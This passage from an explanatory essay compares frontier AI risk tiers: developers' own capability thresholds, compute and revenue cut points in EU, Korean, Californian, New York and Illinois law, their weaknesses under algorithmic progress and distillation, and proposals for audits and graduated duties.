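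Staff also use levels to determine when they have to act. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as High in cyber, added safeguards and limited some uses to vetted customers. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic had dropped cyber from its list of thresholds two months earlier, so its policy didn't require a particular response. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions, but it had made no published promise that outsiders could hold it to.

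Many policies have similar gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with results from 8 to 34 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from mature industries, and they are based on what companies had promised, which may differ from what they do.

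Some commitments also depend on competitors. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may also consider models already on the market when judging whether a release is acceptable. This can be reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equally capable one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious developer effectively sets the standard for all of them.

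A capability level commits a developer to very little if its safeguards are undecided. One critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, but it tightened many of the relevant controls only in August 2026, after it suspected that Astra had reached that level.

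An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the results fit the capability level's wording and whether the safeguards were in place before release. Until recently, the companies did most of this checking themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. These assessors could see evidence that OpenAI can't safely publish, including details of unpatched software flaws. They will find it easier to confirm that OpenAI tested a model as promised than to decide whether two compromised systems count as "many".

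## Legal tiers for AI based on computing power, revenue and use

AI developers can change the capability levels they write for themselves. Legislators in the European Union, South Korea and three American states have added tiers that developers can't change. Most of these tiers depend on how much computation was used to train a model, and some also depend on the developer's revenue. Training computation is far easier to establish than whether a model could carry out a serious attack. The EU and South Korea also separately group AI systems by what people use them for, without any cut points.

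### Groups by use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, for which providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbot providers must tell users they are talking to a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. The Act imposes almost no duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

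Officials often draw these groups as a pyramid with four levels, but no quantity rises from one level to the next. The same is true of the body-armour levels, but the AI groups are less orderly because a system can belong to two at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also tell the applicants that it is a machine.

Disputes over borderline systems are about what the categories mean, so better measurement wouldn't settle them. The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they only do a narrow procedural task. Software that puts CVs into a common format probably qualifies for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants doesn't. Grouping by use has the advantage of being closely tied to harm, since a small, cheap model can unfairly reject a loan applicant as easily as a large one.

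Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar category called high-impact AI. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives recruitment and loan screening as examples. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that in January 2026 the Korean government thought no domestic service yet qualified, though highly automated vehicles might later. Both the Korean and EU laws set technical thresholds and also classify AI by its use, although the same article contrasts Korea's thresholds with the EU's focus on use.

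General-purpose models are hard to group by use because one model can write a poem, rank applicants or help attack a network. Legislators who wanted to regulate these models before anyone had chosen a use for them instead chose a property of the model itself, the amount of compute used to train it.

### The cut points in force

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of that time they spent on useful work. The other uses the size of the model and its training data:

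training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are those in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Another 2 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's cut point.

The table gives each cut point as the law stood in December 2026. The American rows follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Korean rows follow Shin & Kim.

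| Law | Cut point | Main duties above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a short report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
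| California SB 53 | The same, and revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE | The same, and revenue above $500 million | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
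| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, and revenue above $500 million | Disclosure statement; later a safety framework and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, cutting-edge technology, and likely wide and significant effects on basic rights | Assess and reduce risks, set up a risk-management system, report the results to the ministry | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace |
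| Korea AI Basic Act, foreign providers | Revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or over 1 million daily users in Korea | Appoint a representative in Korea | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models, unless the provider can persuade the Commission otherwise. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A lower tier covers all general-purpose models, whose providers must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model which can generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

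The American laws are so alike because New York and Illinois largely followed California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final changes to New York's act on 27 March 2026. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models nationwide.

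The 10²⁶ threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. None of these legislators derived the figure from injuries or losses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the figure, and Korean officials cited it when they chose their own. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the state laws dropped. Those laws cover only models with broad training data and general abilities, so they exclude a specialised protein-design model, however dangerous it might be.

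The state laws set a cut point based on harm by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Nobody can measure that harm before it happens, so the laws use compute to decide who has to look for such risks. Large developers must then set capability thresholds, which may have several tiers, in their own frameworks. California therefore sorts models twice, first by the amount of compute, which is easy to determine, and then by the kind of testing and judgement that developers already used for their own levels.

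### From compute to capability

Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for the harm it might cause. A model trained with a thousand times as much compute as another from the same period will almost certainly be more capable, but one trained with only about three times as much could easily be less capable.

Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. It explained that OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to give a smaller model extra training in reasoning than to enlarge the first and most expensive stage of training. A compute threshold set between the two models would therefore have missed GPT-5 while covering GPT-4.5. OpenAI didn't publish either compute figure, and Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again. The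 case shows that a more capable model can use less training compute, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

Better algorithms weaken the link steadily. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. If an ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, it would then take

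10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

two years later. A developer could build a model with the same ability at about a ninth of the EU's cut point. An ability that first needed 10²⁶ operations would drop below 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, so the two-year figure ranges from 3.6 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated some of the innovations in small experiments and found that much of the gain appears only at large scale. Small models may therefore have improved more slowly than a threefold rate suggests. Even at the slow end of the interval, though, the EU's threshold would within two years no longer cover some models with an ability that it covers now.

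The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results comparable to those of leading American models. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above, a third of the EU's cut point.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model acquires some of the larger one's skill with little computing power. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly by its reasoning model R1. The distilled model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's answers, the resulting model solved 47 per cent.

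As first signed, New York's act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, as JD Supra explained, but the amended definitions have no such clause. In all three states, the compute count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. On a plain reading, it leaves out the compute that someone else spent on the larger model from which a model was distilled. The EU's guidelines count the compute spent on generating artificial training data, which accounts for only part of the missing compute.

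A developer can also improve results after training by letting the model work longer on each task, as larger token budgets did in the network-attack test. None of the legal cut points counts this computation. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers keep shifting effort from training to use, limits on training compute will miss more of what makes a model powerful. The danger will also depend more on who can pay for the computation, which a regulator can't learn from the model alone.

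### From capability to harm

The second link depends on what people do with the model. Restricting access lowers the exposure factor that Anterola and colleagues use, but it doesn't change the training compute. A developer that keeps a model inside the company avoids misuse by the public but may still lose control of the model, so the American laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

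This link also changes over time. A model that can find software flaws may be very dangerous when defenders don't have the same ability. Two years later, defenders may have used similar models to repair the flaws, so a cheap model with the same ability would add less harm than the first one did. There may be no comparable repair for biological weapons. Whether a regulator should worry about old abilities in cheap models therefore depends on the danger, and a single figure for compute can't reflect this.

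The direction in which the cut point should move also depends on its purpose. Legislators would have to lower it about threefold a year to keep covering models with a given level of ability, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models, because Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. A fixed cut point serves both purposes less well each year. Starting from 10²⁵, the cut point would need to be about 10²⁴ after two years for the first purpose and at least 1.6 × 10²⁶ for the second.

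California's legislature chose the second aim. In SB 53's findings, it describes tracking the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, and accepts that those companies' models may need further legislation if they become dangerous. This is reasonable if new dangers appear first in the largest models and give society enough warning to prepare.

### What compute does well

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defended it as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve closer attention, then use other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast to support a fixed threshold. She suggested thresholds that move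 with the models released each year, and an index combining compute with other measures of risk.

Compute still has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer has to reserve chips and choose a model size before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use, whereas capabilities can't be tested until training is well under way. An inspector can check the developer's stated total against electricity bills and chip purchases, or against a cloud provider's invoice. At any given time, a much more capable model still requires more compute, which limits how capable a model a developer can build while staying under the threshold.

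Most small developers, including university laboratories, cannot afford enough computing to reach the legal thresholds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the lower rate, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and the price falls as chips improve.

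The measure, like the cutting load, has some error. The EU's guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is within 30 per cent, so a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. That error is small compared with the threefold change from a single year of better algorithms, so a more exact count of operations would do little to improve the sorting.

Most of the work since 2024 has tried to repair compute thresholds rather than defend or reject them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways to raise a model's abilities without raising its counted compute, including fine-tuning and reuse of existing models, and proposes changes to the counting rules. Others still object to the whole approach. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF called Korea's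 compute threshold a blunt obligation and wanted regulators to oversee how systems perform. Performance is closer to harm than compute is, but oversight of performance comes later, which may be too late for a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

### How many models, and whether developers stay below

In June 2025, roughly two years after GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI counted more than 30. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with more added each year than the year before. For a limit that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

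Few models had passed 10²⁶ by late 2025, though Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Yet the Korean government believed in January 2026 that no existing model met its test, according to a news report in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Both can be true because Korea's law also requires cutting-edge technology and a likely wide effect on people's rights. A developer therefore can't tell from compute alone whether the Korean duties apply.

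No published study appears to have found bunching of the kind described in earlier sections, with training runs that stop just short of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because many developers no longer state their training compute, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would hide a cluster of models at 95 per cent of the limit. The EU could get better data, since providers of all general-purpose models must record training compute in their technical documentation, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for it.

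There are also reasons to expect less bunching among AI models than among refrigerators. A developer that increases its compute fourfold with each model might go from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, passing the American line without training a model near it. It would lose far more by halving its planned compute than it would save on paperwork. California's lower tier requires little beyond a contact address, the release date, the languages and outputs a model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, which most companies publish anyway.

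The EU's duties are heavier, and its fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which the legislature cut from $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If any companies are stopping short of a cut point, they are most likely stopping just under 10²⁵ because they could barely afford to exceed it.

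### Revenue as a second measure

The $500 million revenue test indicates whether a developer can afford to write a framework and commission assessments, not how dangerous its model is. SB 53 describes the companies it is meant to cover as "well-resourced".

New York first tried to measure resources by spending. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the state's original definition of a frontier model combined 10²⁶ operations with more than $100 million in computing costs. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue figure.

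Revenue is simpler to establish than the cost of training because accountants already calculate it. The cost of training depends on whether a company rents or owns its chips, and on how it spreads their price over several years. The law also adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

But a revenue test misses a company that has billions from investors and nothing yet to sell. It could train the largest model in the world and have to file only the short report and the incident reports in California. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would stay out of the upper tier until January 2028. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers regulate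 the company instead of the model, perhaps once its yearly spending on AI research reaches a set amount. That would cover the company without sales and avoid arguments about the compute in any one model, but it would also bring back the accounting questions that New York had just avoided.

### When someone else's training pushes a model over

Companies often train existing models further, and the laws differ on who is then responsible. If one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a second adds 0.6 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶.

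In Korea, a draft notice from the science ministry would place all the duties on the second company if its changes to the first company's model count as substantial. The software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (August 2026). BSA argued that the second company would have to assess risks from the first company's training data and design decisions, which it never saw, while the first company would have no duties because its own model was below the limit. BSA wants each company to be responsible for what it did. The objection is fair, although BSA's members would benefit from lighter duties.

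BSA also pointed out that the draft counts all training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but lets a company leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to performance. The draft doesn't define "substantial", so a company close to the threshold could argue that a failed experiment or one stage of fine-tuning shouldn't count.

California's text appears to produce the opposite result. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, more compute than the limit. Neither company in the example has done so, so on a plain reading neither would have any duties. Under the EU's guidelines, the first company would already be over 10²⁵ and would keep its duties. The second would take on duties as a provider only if it had used more than a third of the compute used in the original training. That fraction is also a cut point, and a fairly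 arbitrary one, but both companies can work out beforehand whether the duties apply to them.

### Four ways to correct the sorting

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The law requires it to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible tests of legal certainty for the proposed corrections.

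The EU lets officials make exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include its size, its test results, the tools it can use and how many people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Of the laws in the table, only the EU's has a ready way to cover a powerful model trained with little compute, such as one produced by distillation. A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

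The drawback is that a provider just below the cut point can't be sure of staying outside the tier, and an unexpected designation would come after it had trained the model and perhaps released it. Each case also needs expert staff on both sides. If only a few models a year are in doubt, this is much less of a burden than lowering the cut point for everyone. Most providers would still know their position from the compute figure alone, and above the cut point the burden of proof falls on the company, which has the evidence.

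Changing the cut point is easier to administer. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block but don't have to pass. Korea's figure is in a government decree, and BSA expects a study group that the ministry set up in March 2026 to consider whether compute is still the right measure. In the American states, only the legislature can change the threshold, though officials in all three will send it recommendations. Developers would still have a clear number under any of these arrangements, as long as they hear of a change before they commit to a training run. But an amendment can't make one number both catch efficient models and keep up with the frontier. Lowering it would bring in many harmless models, and raising it would miss more of the efficient ones.

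A law can also combine several measures, and joining them with "and" or "or" affects which models it catches. Suppose 10 of 50 new models are dangerous, and a compute limit catches 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Requiring models to meet a second condition as well can exclude some of the 12 harmless models, but the law will still miss the other two dangerous ones. If meeting either condition is enough, the law may catch those two, along with more harmless models.

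Korea requires a model to meet all three of its conditions, so its rule is likely to miss an efficient model, and reasonable people could interpret two of the conditions differently. The American upper tier also requires every condition to be met, but its second measure is an ordinary accounting figure, which adds little uncertainty. An index of the kind Hooker suggested could weigh many measures, but developers would argue over the weights and couldn't calculate their score until they had a finished model to test.

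The last correction is to raise duties in smaller steps. If duties costing $6 million a year all begin at 10²⁶ operations, a developer whose model would slightly exceed that point saves $6 million a year by stopping short. If the duties instead begin in three $2 million steps at different points, stopping short of any one step saves only $2 million a year. A model placed in the wrong tier also has duties closer to the ones it should have. Smaller steps create more boundaries to argue about, as the narrower glove levels do, but each one matters less.

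The EU already sets lighter duties for general-purpose models trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and some American states require more of large developers than of small ones. Illinois gives a company 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer before the audit duty begins, so rising revenue does not immediately put it in breach.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit that could serve as further steps. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the companies closest to the state of the art. The upper two levels aren't yet feasible.

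They define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps up with the technology without amendment, and using less compute doesn't exempt an efficient model. But it does poorly on California's tests. A developer can't know before training how good its rivals' models will be when training ends, and someone has to decide which model is the state of the art and how far behind the others are. A model would also leave the group as newer ones appeared, just as a football helmet can drop from green to yellow.

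Audits are expensive, and their value depends on the auditors. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that standards for outside assessment of AI companies were only beginning to form. Illinois's first audits of large developers are due in 2028, and until those standards exist, developers can't know in detail what auditors will ask of them or what the audits will cost.
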